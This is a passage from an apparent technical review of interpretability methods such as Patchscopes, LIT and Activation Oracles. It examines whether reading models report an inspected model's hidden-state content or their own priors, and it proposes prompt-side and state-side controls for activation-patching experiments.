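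LIT did better than the source text on both tasks about athletes, and Li and colleagues' claim that reconstruction always wins at a matched layer doesn't hold for those tasks. LIT's advantage could come from privileged information or from the scoring, which covers only the first 20 tokens. LIT has learned to answer briefly, while an ordinary chat model may run out of tokens before it reaches the answer.

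Reconstruction shows that a reading model could answer these questions by recovering the text and then using its own knowledge, but not that LIT works this way. A state that contained both "United States" and "dollar" would produce the same scores. The benchmark is flawed because a method can pass it without providing new information about the inspected model.

Some of LIT's answers do look like repeated source text. Li and colleagues took the states from a fragment about "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin" and changed only the question:

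| Wording of the question | LIT's answer | Likely source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "The official currency of x" | the New Zealand fifty-cent coin | the source text |
| "The monetary unit of x" | the New Zealand dollar | general knowledge |
| The same question, plus a statement that the currency must be the shekel | "indeed the Shekel" | the target prompt |

The word "dollar" isn't in the source text, so either the inspected model had already added it to the states or the reading model supplied it. The output doesn't show which, because both models are copies of Llama 3.1 and either could have supplied the word from its training.

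Later work on trained readers also discusses this explanation. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* lists text inversion and answers from the reader's own weights as alternative explanations for apparent successes. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a small reader trained only to reconstruct source text from Llama 3.1's states scored 0.348 on question answering, slightly below the 0.374 of a same-sized reader trained on questions. The reconstruction-trained reader scored 0.409 after preference training, which teaches a model to favour better outputs over worse ones. This makes it somewhat more plausible that a reader can do well on this kind of benchmark by recovering the text.

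### People who don't exist

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues made up 72 people and gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. Other language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person. Li and colleagues trained the inspected model, but not the reading model, on these texts. They then took hidden states from "My name is" followed by the person's name, and used target prompts such as "The country of origin for x".

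The PersonaQA dataset has three versions. In the first, the facts fit the stereotypes that a name suggests. In PersonaQA-Shuffled, the facts are reassigned among the names, and in PersonaQA-Fantasy, both the names and the facts are invented. The accuracies below are averages over the six attributes for Llama 3.1.

| Version | Example | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaQA | Mohammad Aziz, from Pakistan, likes cricket | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
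| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, from France, likes skiing | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna, from Veloria, likes zephyrball | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT named the right country for 72 per cent of the people in the first version, but for only 3 per cent in the shuffled version. The first result alone would look like a successful reading of the inspected model's new knowledge, since no reading model had been trained on facts about this Mohammad Aziz.

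Li and colleagues then scored the same kind of answers against the original facts. When LIT read the states of a model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answer was the original, stereotypical country 94 per cent of the time. For example, the inspected model had learned that Aziz came from France, but the reading model's answer was Pakistan. The state must have conveyed the name, or at least where such a name is common, and the reading model's prior supplied the rest of the answer. Oddly, 94 per cent is higher than the 72 per cent for the model that had learned the stereotypical facts, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

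Patchscopes did better than LIT on the shuffled people, with accuracies of 0.24 for sports and 0.27 for board games. To check these results, Li and colleagues prompted an ordinary Llama 3.1 once for each layer of the reading model, with different random seeds and no hidden states, and counted a success if any of the answers was right. It scored 0.19 on both. Few sports and board games are popular, so repeated guesses explain most of the apparent success.

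In the fantasy version, the reading model can't guess the answers unless it has learned the made-up words, and both methods scored zero on every attribute. The inspected model had learned many of the facts. When Li and colleagues prompted it directly with phrases such as "Gravos Brixuna is from", its accuracy ranged from 0.50 for board games to 0.92 for music.

These facts aren't privileged by Li and colleagues' definition, because anyone could get them by prompting the inspected model. The experiment uses a weaker standard, which counts information as privileged if the reading model can't infer it from the source text. This is still a fair test of a Patchscope, because a method that can't report information easily obtained by prompting is unlikely to be much use for finding information that prompting doesn't reveal.

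### Facts that only the reading model knows

If the reading model relies on its own knowledge, it should also report facts that the inspected model lacks. To test this, Li and colleagues made a larger fantasy dataset with 200 people and at most ten possible answers for each attribute. They trained the reading model on it and had it read the states of an ordinary Llama 3.1, which had never seen the names. A faithful reading would score zero because Llama had not learned any of these facts.

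The scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.50. The table compares them with an earlier experiment in which the inspected model had learned the facts too:

| Attribute | Patchscopes, inspected model knows | Patchscopes, inspected model doesn't | LIT, inspected model knows | LIT, inspected model doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Food | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
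| Music | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Sport | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Board game | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Both methods did slightly better on average when the inspected model contained none of the tested facts. An ordinary Llama 3.1 can't have stored the name of a country invented for this experiment, so the correct words in those columns came from the reading model. A researcher who saw only the outputs would have wrongly concluded that the inspected model stored these facts.

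The two experiments aren't perfectly matched, which makes their similar scores harder to interpret. When both models had trained on the fantasy facts, the test used 40 people the reading model had not learned about, whereas in the reversed test it knew the people. When Li and colleagues prompted the reading model directly before LIT training, its accuracy was 0.93 for food and 0.97 for sport. If the patched state had told the reading model who the person was, it should have done much better in the reversed test than the 0.45 for food and 0.26 for sport it reached with LIT.

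The reading model may therefore have recalled facts about the right person in some cases and picked a likely answer from a short list in others. The content comes from the reading model in both cases, but the state determines which facts appear only in the first. With ten equally common answers, a single guess is right 10 per cent of the time, and a Patchscope gets a new attempt at each target layer. Li and colleagues don't report their repeated-guessing check for this dataset, where the short lists make it more important.

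They found a similar pattern with a few-shot prompt that listed names with short descriptions, modelled on the one for Diana. They varied which models had learned the shuffled facts. When the reading model was an ordinary Llama 3.1, accuracy stayed at 0.01 to 0.03 whether or not the inspected model had learned them. When both models had learned them, accuracy rose to between 0.19 and 0.35. The results table omits the case where only the reading model had learned the facts, so the experiment shows that the reading model's knowledge was necessary but not whether it was enough.

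### Missing from the state, or missed by the reader

The zero scores on the fantasy people are the most striking result in the paper, and there are at least three ways to explain them:

- The fact was in the inspected model's weights but never entered the hidden state.
- The state identified the person, but only the inspected model's later layers could turn that into "Veloria".
- The state contained the fact in a form that this reading model couldn't use.

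The first two are quite likely given how the experiment worked. "My name is Gravos Brixuna" contains no question about a country, and the states came from the first half of the model. If Llama 3.1 recalls Veloria only late in a run, and only when prompted for the country, as GPT-2 Medium did with Poland's capital, the patched state may not contain Veloria. The Patchscope would then be right to leave it out, and the zero would not be evidence that it is unfaithful.

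Li and colleagues trained a linear probe to see whether the facts were there. They used the larger fantasy dataset, took the layer-15 state at the last token of each name, and trained on 160 people. On the other 40, the probe's accuracy was:

| | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Inspected model, asked directly | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

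With ten equally common answers, guessing would score 0.10. A score of 0.18 is seven people out of 40, and a guesser would do at least that well about one time in ten. A score of 0.38 is 15 people, which would almost never happen by chance. This suggests the states contain some information about food. But the answers may not be equally common, and the paper doesn't report how well a probe would do by always giving the most common one.

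The low scores don't show that the other facts are absent. The probe was trained on 160 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, for only five iterations, and a fact could also be present without being linearly readable. On countries, the probe did nearly as well as the inspected model, which had barely learned them. On sport, the difference between 0.25 and 0.97 could reflect information that the state lacks or that the probe missed.

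Li and colleagues say that knowledge in the probe's answers is more likely to come from the states than from the probe, but they take the reading model's answers about the same 40 people as a sign that it needs to share the inspected model's knowledge. However, the reading model hadn't learned the facts about those people. In training, it had learned the possible answers, such as the names of the made-up countries, and which of them applied to other people. If it did better than guessing, the extra accuracy would have to come from the states, just as with the probe. LIT's average of 0.24 is close to the probe's 0.25, so the two results support much the same conclusion, and both lack a proper baseline for guessing.

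In another experiment, a state conveyed something that the reading model couldn't have supplied itself. The source prompt lists a person's country, food, sport and other attributes from the shuffled dataset and ends with "Their name is", so the inspected model has to infer the name. The reading model had learned the original dataset, which pairs the same names with different facts. When it read states from layers 30 and 31, close to the end of the model, it produced part of the correct name in 14 per cent of cases. When the inspected model had also learned only the original facts, the reading model never produced any part of the correct name.

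It never produced a full name, and Li and colleagues attribute the partial successes to the inspected model being about to write the first name anyway. They suggest that the logit lens would be enough for this purpose. That seems right, but the name still came from the inspected model's knowledge. The main difference from the failed tests is that this source prompt made the inspected model recall the answer. A fantasy source prompt ending in "Gravos Brixuna comes from the country of" would show whether the same is true of Veloria.

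Errors can also come from the reading model. When Ministral read Llama 3.1's states, LIT's accuracy on currencies dropped from 0.79 to zero, although the states were the same. For a text about paella and the Balearic Islands, Ministral named Japan as the country of origin. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes a model's advantage in reading its own states to architecture, because another model must first align its vectors with those states. Li and colleagues say their cross-model training may simply have been inadequate. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* supports the second explanation, because its reader from the Qwen family did slightly better on Llama 3.1's states than a reader built from Llama 3.1 itself.

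Neither the Patchscopes researchers nor LIT's developers appear to have published a reply, although Li and colleagues thank Ghandeharioun and LIT's first author, Alexander Pan, for conversations about the work. The closest thing to a reply is from a different team that built on LIT. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that readers with more varied training can recover biographical facts that fine-tuning put into an inspected model, even when the input text doesn't contain them and the reader has never trained on states from a fine-tuned model. If that result holds up, at least some such facts reach the hidden states, and the zeros on the fantasy people reflect both the readers Li and colleagues used and the states themselves.

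Another approach is to use questions on which two models disagree, as Li and colleagues recommend for future work. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) uses such questions to study whether hidden states reveal if a model's answer is correct. For factual questions, a model's own states were more informative than another model's from the early to middle layers onward. For mathematics, they had no advantage at any layer. The result is about whether answers are correct, not what they say, but it suggests that states can carry knowledge specific to one model and that a test has to include disagreements to detect it.

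## Controls that separate the state's contribution from the prompt's

The tests with purple broccoli and invented people show what a reading model adds from its own knowledge, but both need specially made data, and the second also needs retrained models. Rerunning an ordinary experiment with one part changed takes less work. Prompt-side controls change only the target prompt, and state-side controls change only the patched vector.

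Let $s(T, v)$ be the average score of the explanations that the reading model writes when the target prompt is $T$ and the patched vector is $v$. Papers on patching usually report $s(T, h)$, where $h$ is the real state. A control gives a second score to compare with $s(T, h)$.

### Changing the target prompt

Each of these controls keeps the hidden state, the layers and the reading model as they were.

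| Control | What else stays fixed | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Null prompt | the placeholders | the content doesn't depend on demonstrations |
| Reassigned labels | every example and every label, but not which goes with which | the model doesn't need correct pairs |
| New order | every demonstration, word for word | it doesn't matter which demonstration comes last |
| Demonstrations from unrelated tasks | the format | the content didn't come from the original demonstrations |

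A null prompt removes both the content and the format of the demonstrations. Most scoring relies on that format, so Ramati and colleagues could not score InSPEcT's null-prompt outputs automatically with ROUGE-1. Suppose the reference is "Classify the sentiment as positive or negative" and the model writes "What a wonderful, moving film". The output clearly reflects sentiment, but it shares no important word with the reference. One solution is to have a judge match each output to one of four possible sources, without knowing which prompt produced it. A judge who guesses at random will be right 25 per cent of the time on average, whatever form the output takes.

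Reassigning labels is a weak test for copying. If the entity prompt calls Syria an "American actor" and DiCaprio a "Country in the Middle East", both phrases are still there to copy. An unchanged score would also not be surprising, since random labels made little difference in Min and colleagues' work on classification. A changed output can be more informative. If the state of another film star now produces "Country in the Middle East", the model has probably matched the star to DiCaprio and copied the description next to his name.

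Reordering the demonstrations also keeps every label word, so it can only detect effects of position. But testing every order is easy, because three demonstrations have only six.

Replacing the prompt's demonstrations with ones from unrelated tasks comes closest to separating the effect of format from that of content, provided that the new demonstrations match the old ones in length, punctuation and number of labels. However, the new content can also affect the output. After three descriptions of chemical elements, for example, a model might describe Paris Hilton as a metal. The resulting low score would reflect interference from the new prompt and would not show that the old prompt had supplied the right answer. It is therefore better to use several unrelated sets of demonstrations than one.

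### Changing the patched vector

State-side controls keep the target prompt, the layers and the scoring.

| Control | What sits at the placeholder | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched baseline | the placeholder's own state | the prompt and the prior are enough |
| Zero vector | a vector of zeros | the answer needs no content from the vector |
| Mean state | the average of many real states | what the states have in common is enough |
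| Random vector of matched length | a random direction, as long as the real state | any disturbance of that size is enough |
| Mismatched state | a real state from an unrelated input | the description doesn't depend on this input |

The unpatched baseline can be too low because "x" has a meaning of its own. If the model responds with "Variable representing any number of things", it scores zero on film stars, though the same prompt might have produced "American actor" with a less distinctive vector in place of "x". BALOR's unpatched baseline can instead be too high, because its prompt writes the noun out and so also gives the model the subject's identity.

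A position patched with a zero vector doesn't stay empty, because the next layer adds its attention output to the zeros. In Llama models, an all-zero state attends equally to every earlier token, so the position receives an average of the whole target prompt, including the demonstrations. The score with a zero vector may therefore overstate what the prompt contributes when a real state is present.

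The mean state has the advantage of coming from real states. But the average of 200 film stars' states may still convey "film star", and subtracting its score would leave that shared information out of the result. Averaging also cancels differences between the states, so the mean usually has a smaller norm than a typical state and may need rescaling.

Random vectors of matched length are a popular control and easy to make, but they are unlike real states. In a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, the cosine similarity between a random vector and any given direction is typically around $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, where 1 means the same direction. Barez and colleagues warn that even a real state, patched into a foreign prompt, can push the model outside the conditions it was trained for, and a random vector can push it further. If the model responds with gibberish, the control scores zero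 and the real state looks informative by comparison, even if the prompt would have supplied the answer had the model been working normally.

Mismatched states avoid this problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends patching unrelated states as one of the controls that strengthen a patching experiment. But a mismatched state has content of its own, which can hide the prompt's default answer. Suppose the entity prompt makes the model write "American actor" whenever the patched state contains no usable information. Patching in the state of "Tokyo" makes the model write "Capital of Japan" instead, which scores zero as a description of Will Smith. Subtracting that score from the real one then credits Will Smith's state with a phrase that the prompt would have supplied anyway. A zero or random vector is more likely to expose that default.

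The choice of mismatch also determines what the control tests. Replacing Will Smith with Tokyo tests whether the state conveys a person rather than a city, while replacing him with another American actor tests whether it conveys anything more specific.

### Why the two kinds of control must be crossed

A null prompt with a real state shows what the model can write without demonstrations, but some of that may come from its prior. A few-shot prompt with a random vector shows what the model can write without the state, but not whether the demonstrations supplied content or only helped the model respond in the right form. A crossed design runs every prompt with every kind of vector. The scores in this example are invented:

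| | Real state | Random state | State effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Null prompt | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Prompt effect | 0.50 | 0.53 | |

The state effect is the difference between the real and random states under one prompt. The prompt effect is the difference between the two prompts with one kind of state. The interaction measures how much the state effect depends on the prompt. With $F$ for the few-shot prompt, $N$ for the null prompt and $r$ for the random state, it is

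$$[s(F,h) - s(F,r)] - [s(N,h) - s(N,r)] = 0.35 - 0.38 = -0.03$$

The crossed scores show that the few-shot prompt reaches 0.55 without any information about the source, and that the real state adds about 0.35. A paper that reported only the combined score of 0.90 would hide this split and make the method look excellent. The state adds almost the same amount under the null prompt, so its contribution doesn't depend on these demonstrations. The demonstrations add about 0.5 whether or not the state is real.

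Leaving out any of the four scores could change the conclusion. Suppose the null prompt with a random state had scored 0.38 instead of 0.02. The real state would then add only 0.02 under the null prompt, and the interaction would be 0.33. The state would still matter, but the model could use it only with the demonstrations.

An interaction near zero is hard to interpret because scores can't exceed 1. Under the few-shot prompt, the real state raises the score by 0.35 out of a possible 0.45, or 78 per cent of the remaining gap. Under the null prompt, it raises the score by 0.38 out of a possible 0.98, or 39 per cent. By the percentages, the demonstrations help the model use the state. The raw differences and the percentages are both correct, so anyone claiming that the state and the prompt work independently should say which scale they are using.

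The averages also don't show which individual explanations depended on the real state. If each description is either right or wrong, replacing the random state with the real one turned a wrong description into a right one for between 35 and 45 per cent of sources. The other right descriptions were also right with the random state, and the scores can't show whether the model used the real state for those. Comparing the two outputs for each source would give the exact percentage.

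The prompt effect of 0.53 combines format and content. A third prompt, with demonstrations from unrelated tasks, could separate them. If it scored 0.10 with a random state, then 0.08 of the effect would come from the format and 0.45 from the content of the original demonstrations, assuming the unrelated demonstrations caused no interference.

The choice of sources can also limit how high a prompt can score without the state. If a test has four equally common answers and each output gives one answer, a vector with no information about the source can't average more than 0.25. For such a vector to score 0.55, some answers would have to be more common than others, or the scoring rule would have to give partial credit.

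### Counting a success at any layer

Counting a success at any target layer, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues did for attribute extraction, gives a method many chances, much like the search over InSPEcT's layer pairs. If each of $N$ independent outputs has probability $p$ of being right by luck, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If a test counts a method as successful when at least one of 32 layers gives a correct output, a method with an independent 10 per cent chance of being correct at each layer would succeed $1 - 0.9^{32}$, or 97 per cent, of the time.

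Similarity between neighbouring layers lowers this figure too. If all 32 outputs for a source were always the same, the chance would still be 10 per cent. If the layers formed four blocks of eight, with identical outputs within a block and independent outputs between blocks, the chance would be $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34 per cent. The size of the advantage depends on how strongly the outputs are correlated, which the formula doesn't measure.

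Running the control with the same number of tries directly measures the advantage of having several tries. The tries should also be correlated in the same way. If the real condition patches one state into 32 layers, the control should patch one substitute vector into the same 32 layers, because a fresh random vector at each layer would probably produce more varied outputs and have a better chance of succeeding by chance. Mismatched states make the correlation easy to match, because a researcher can take them from the same layers as the real states.

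Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, patched hidden states one at a time from step-by-step arithmetic solutions into runs that asked for only the final number. For Llama 3.1 8B, at least one patch produced the right answer for 99.5 per cent of problems, but individual patches succeeded between 18 and 33 per cent of the time, depending on the layer.

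The researchers tried each token at about half the layers, so a 200-token solution in a 32-layer model allows roughly 3,200 attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of 0.2 per cent per attempt would be enough to solve 99.8 per cent of problems at least once. Solving 99.5 per cent of problems this way is therefore weak evidence that the states contain the answer. Better evidence comes from a single fixed location, defined by its relative position in the solution and its layer, which worked for 71 to 80 per cent of problems when the model had room to write out its reasoning. This test allowed only one attempt per problem, although the researchers chose the location using the same problems.

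Another solution is to choose the layer on one set of sources and test it on another. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes how this can go wrong. One of its tests takes the candidate layers from separate data but still picks the best layer and position within each case. The paper's held-out test avoids this by fixing the sites before evaluating the remaining cases and their matched controls.

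Testing a method at a single fixed layer may understate what it can do, because Vicuna might identify Diana at layer 6 and another person at layer 4. Reporting both the fixed-layer score and the best score across layers, each with its own control, would show how much searching over layers adds.

### Real, random and zero patches compared

The most complete comparison is in Tai (2026), *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, which tests causal patching, not written explanations. Each prompt contains an arithmetic problem and misleading extra text, which is a set of worked examples with wrong labels in the few-shot condition and a riddle in the puzzle condition. Tai kept only problems that the model solved without the extra text and got wrong with it, then replaced one hidden state, at the first generated token, and counted how often this restored the correct answer.

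The real state came from the model's successful run on the same problem. The table shows the percentage of right answers with that state and with three substitutes:

| Condition | Problems | Real state | Random vector | Zero vector | State from another layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, few-shot | 22 | 45.5 | 36.4–50.0 | 40.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama3-8B, few-shot | 100 | 70 | 52 | 52 | 12 |
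| Qwen2.5-7B, puzzle | 100 | 40 | 42 | 20 | 25 |
| Llama3-8B, puzzle | 100 | 45 | 40–45 | 31 | 50 |

In Qwen's few-shot condition, the real state did no better than the best of three random draws and only slightly better than a vector of zeros. Without a patch, the score was zero because Tai had selected problems that the model got wrong. The real state's 45.5-point gain over that baseline is therefore not enough to show that the state carried the answer.

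A vector of zeros can restore the right answer, probably because the target prompt still contains the whole problem. The model can solve the problem once something interrupts the misleading continuation, and many kinds of vector will do that. In that case, the content of the answer comes from the prompt and the model.

On Qwen, real states beat random vectors by an average of 3 points, but with only 22 problems, the 95 per cent interval ran from −18 to +27, too wide to show either a difference or equivalence. In Llama's few-shot condition, real states beat both random and zero vectors by 18 points, with an interval from 8 to 28, although Tai used only one random seed there. In the puzzle conditions, real states beat zero vectors but not random ones, so a researcher who used only zeros as a control would have overestimated the importance of the state's content.

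States from another layer can be a misleading control, because a real state in the wrong place can evidently do more damage than noise. In both few-shot conditions, these states did much worse than random vectors or zeros. Llama's real state beat them by 58 points, compared with 18 for random vectors and zeros.

Tai also patched in states from other problems in Qwen's puzzle condition. At the best layer, these recovered the answers to 43 per cent of 30 problems, compared with 60 per cent for states from the same problem. In a similar test on 31 problems, a single state reused for every problem recovered 55 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for the matching states and 39 per cent for random vectors. These samples are small, but a state that recovers more than half the answers to other problems can't be carrying those answers. It may carry something more general, such as an ordinary start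 to a solution.

The choice of layer inflated some of these scores. The 60 per cent was measured on the same 30 problems Tai used to select the layer. A rerun on 100 problems with that layer fixed gave 47 per cent. When Tai split the original problems in half at random, the same layer was best in both halves in only a third of the splits.

Tai proves that results from real states alone can't settle the question. Suppose real states recover 45 per cent of answers. Random vectors might also recover 45 per cent, or only 5 per cent. The real-state results are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only those results can tell the cases apart. Even a rule that guesses at random will be wrong at least half the time in the worst case. The argument doesn't depend on arithmetic, so it also applies to a table of Patchscopes accuracies.

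The paper also gives a sufficient sample size. If $\Delta$ is the distance between the true advantage and the threshold that a researcher wants to test, and $\alpha$ is the acceptable error rate, then

$$n = \frac{2}{\Delta^2} \ln\frac{2}{\alpha}$$

paired sources are enough. For a distance of 10 percentage points and an error rate of 5 per cent, that is about 740. Fewer may do, because the real and random patches often succeed on the same easy problems, which makes their difference less variable. Still, 22 is clearly too few to detect a moderate advantage.

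Tai's threshold is generous. The paper labels a result "identity-light", meaning that the particular source matters little, if the upper end of the interval is at most 25 points. Llama's few-shot advantage of 18 points falls outside this label only because its interval extends to 28. If more problems narrowed the interval, the same advantage could count as evidence that the source matters little.

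Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 patches from 100 problems, using only patches that had succeeded with the real state, and replaced the state with a random vector of the same length. The random vectors succeeded in 20.7 per cent of these patches, and the researchers conclude that general disturbance accounts for roughly a fifth of the effect. But using only successful patches guarantees the real states a score of 100 per cent, far above their average over all patches, and the researchers report no score for random vectors over all patches. They left out the failures because noise could turn some of them into successes by chance, but the control needs to measure those chance successes.

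They also gradually changed the direction of successful states. Of these states, 82.5 per cent still worked at a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the original, and 33.3 per cent at 0.25. This suggests that the direction matters, but success would also decline somewhat if the states were only lucky disturbances, because similar vectors tend to produce similar outputs.

The same numbers make the 99.5 per cent figure more doubtful. If random vectors succeeded on 20.7 per cent of 65,000 patches, they produced about 13,500 right answers, an average of 135 per problem. A large share of these were probably on easy problems, but random vectors may well have solved most of the 100 problems at least once.

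Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) found a clearer separation in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*. They patched the outputs of selected attention heads in a model with half a billion parameters, using 32 word problems. Patches from the same problem moved the model's predictions closest to those of its step-by-step run. Patches from a different problem had a weaker effect, and random patches did not reproduce the effect.

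Their random control differed from the real condition in how it selected heads as well as in its vectors. They chose heads for the real patches by averaging each head's effect over many tokens, but for the random patches they tried one vector per head and kept the heads that responded best. As they acknowledge, this can select heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. Switching off the heads chosen using random patches reduced step-by-step accuracy from 65.6 per cent to 12.5 or 28.1 per cent, depending on the measure used to choose them, while switching off randomly chosen heads reduced it only to 37.5 per cent. A control should therefore use the same selection procedure as the real condition, as well as the same number of tries.

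*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) tested how models handle words whose stated definition conflicts with their usual meaning, using hidden states from different items as a control. On its recovery scale, 1 means a full return to the expected result. Patches from the same item scored near or above 1 in every model, while patches from different items scored below zero, even in the best of 50 draws per model. The output clearly depended on which item the states came from, but the scores below zero also suggest that the mismatched states interfered, so the gap between matched and mismatched scores overstates what the matching states added.

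*DV-Lens* (2026) edits a model's weights instead of its hidden states. It reports a success rate of 30.82 per cent for its edits and 3.13 per cent for random edits of the same size. As the paper notes, each comparison used only one random edit, so the results don't show how much the control's success rate would vary from one random edit to another.

### Vectors that passed the checks but did something else

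If patching in a hidden state works better than patching in a random vector, the state's content matters, but it may not be what the researcher thinks it is. An experiment with function vectors illustrates this. A function vector represents a task, like the one that made GPT-J continue a sentence about Italy with "Rome".

Researchers extracted vectors from Llama-3.2-3B for moving a month forward by a fixed number of months. For a shift of three, the demonstrations paired March with June and April with July. Some vectors came from demonstrations that covered all twelve months, and others from demonstrations with only four or six. The vectors from the smaller sets passed three standard checks:

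- The model did the task well when it could see the demonstrations.
- Vectors extracted from two separate halves of the prompts were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99.
- Adding the vectors to a prompt without demonstrations roughly tripled average accuracy, from 0.08 to 0.26.

Even so, these vectors mostly made the model name a month next to the one in the question, whatever the intended shift. The average accuracy did not show this because a neighbouring month is the right answer for a shift of one or eleven. To expose the error, the researchers left out the shifts for which the two tasks are hard to tell apart, then subtracted the share of answers that were neighbouring months from the share that were correct. Vectors from all twelve months scored +0.35 on this measure, while those from September to December scored −0.94.

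The usual checks even favoured some of the wrong vectors. With demonstrations from January to June, the model's accuracy on its weakest shift was 0.83, compared with 0.38 for all twelve months, but the resulting vectors scored −0.31. The researchers attribute the problem to too few different months in each prompt, since a few repeated examples leave the task ambiguous. Prompts averaged 8.6 different months in the full set and 3.0 in the smallest sets.

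They also compared two ways of setting the threshold for chance, one using randomly generated data and the other using real vectors with shuffled labels. The random-data threshold was about 150 times lower than the shuffled-label threshold in two tests and 100 times higher in another. This is a further reason to use mismatched states alongside random ones.

These results come from one model and one family of tasks, but the same remedy applies to written explanations. Suppose a method describes the state of "France" as "Country in Europe". The method will outperform random and zero vectors even if the state conveys only the continent. The researcher should name the most likely alternative, here "any European country", and count only cases where that alternative would lead to a different answer.

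### A minimal protocol

The following steps are ordered roughly from least to most effort. Before starting, the researcher should set the scoring rule, choose sources whose answers are equally common, and decide whether a result must appear at one layer or at many to count.

1. **Rescore the existing outputs.** If all sources share a target prompt, the explanation of one source is also the mismatched-state output for every other source. Scoring each explanation against the other sources' references needs no new runs of the model. If the matching references win, the researcher can claim that the explanations vary with the source, and therefore that the states carry some information about it. They can't yet claim that the wording came from the state.

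2. **Run the unpatched baseline, the zero vector and the mean state.** These don't depend on the individual source, so with greedy decoding one run per target prompt and layer is enough for all sources. Patching a state back into the run it came from is a useful check on the code, since the output must not change. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) includes a similar check, along with a patch that must succeed because it goes directly into the layer where the study measures the effect. If the real states beat all three substitutes, the researcher can claim that information about individual sources improves the explanations under this prompt.

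3. **Run several random vectors per source.** Each draw costs as much as the original experiment and should have the same length, layers, number of tries and selection procedure. A clear advantage for the real states supports the claim that the improvement isn't just an effect of disturbing the model.

4. **Cross the vectors with other prompts.** The real, random and mismatched vectors should each go into a null prompt and at least two sets of unrelated demonstrations. If the state effect persists, the researcher can claim that it doesn't depend on the original demonstrations. If the same content also appears with the real states but not with the substitutes, the prompt is unlikely to be its source.

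5. **Freeze every choice and test new sources.** This may take several hundred sources if the expected advantage is small. It supports a numerical claim about how much the state adds for this kind of source, with this reading model and these prompts.

6. **Set the state against the prior.** The data should include cases where the source text contradicts what the reading model expects and cases where it agrees, such as purple and green broccoli, together with a text-only baseline. If the explanations are right in both kinds of case, the researcher can claim that the state conveyed the attribute itself and not just the subject's identity. A claim that the inspected model uses the attribute needs a separate causal patch in the original task.

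## Whether trained explainers avoid the problem

A Patchscope gives a model a task it was not trained on, and demonstrations in the target prompt show it what to do. A reading model trained to describe hidden states doesn't need demonstrations, so the target prompt can be just a question or one fixed sentence, which leaves less text to copy. But the model also learns from training what answers usually look like, so it can give a typical answer whatever vector is at the placeholder.

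### Learning to answer questions about hidden states

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, compare their method to the training of models that answer questions about images. Hidden states take the place of the images. The method is LIT, the trained reader that failed on the invented people, and Pan and colleagues train it as follows:

1. They put a control, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, in front of an ordinary message, and run the inspected model on the result.
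2. They have GPT write questions and answers about the control, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" and "Formal and professional".
3. They patch the saved hidden states into a copy of the inspected model, whose prompt contains the question.
4. They fine-tune the copy to make the right answer more probable.

For a question $q$, an answer $a$ and hidden states $h$, the last step minimises the average of

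$$-\log P(a \mid q, h)$$

Some of the saved states come from the message after the control. Attention carries traces of the control into these states, and the reading model has to use those traces.

Barez and colleagues point out that this training adapts the reading model to patched vectors. They also say it introduces a new difficulty, because the learned mapping from vectors to text may not generalise beyond the training data.

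Karvonen and colleagues trained Activation Oracles with the same approach, using about a million examples from the LatentQA questions, yes/no questions from seven classification datasets, and a context-prediction task. In that task, the oracle receives the states of up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after them.

An oracle's target prompt contains a layer number, one "?" per vector as a placeholder, and a question. After the second layer, the saved vector $v$ is added to the placeholder's own state $h$ instead of replacing it:

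$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The rescaling gives the added vector the same length as the placeholder's own state. If the two point in unrelated directions, their sum has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 to each, so the placeholder's state still makes up half of the input. Training can teach the oracle to ignore the placeholder's state. The formula also rules out a zero-vector control, because a zero vector has no direction to rescale. The nearest equivalent is to add nothing, which is the unpatched baseline.

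### What the question and the training data can supply

The question "Is this a positive sentiment?" contains one of the possible answers, and a yes or no conveys at most one bit about the hidden state. "What is this person's favorite food?" leaves the wording open but limits the answer to foods, and "pizza" is a good guess for any person. The most neutral question in the Activation Oracles experiments is "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" Even this question implies to the oracle that the vector comes from a text.

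When every hidden state is read with the same fixed prompt, the prompt can't cause two descriptions to differ, but the prompt or the training data can still cause what they have in common. For example, if 70 per cent of the training answers about tone were "formal", a reading model could learn to ignore the hidden state, answer "formal" to every question about tone, and be right in 70 per cent of similar test cases. Conditional probing, with the question as the baseline, can measure what the hidden state adds. This requires a second reading model trained on the same questions without hidden states.

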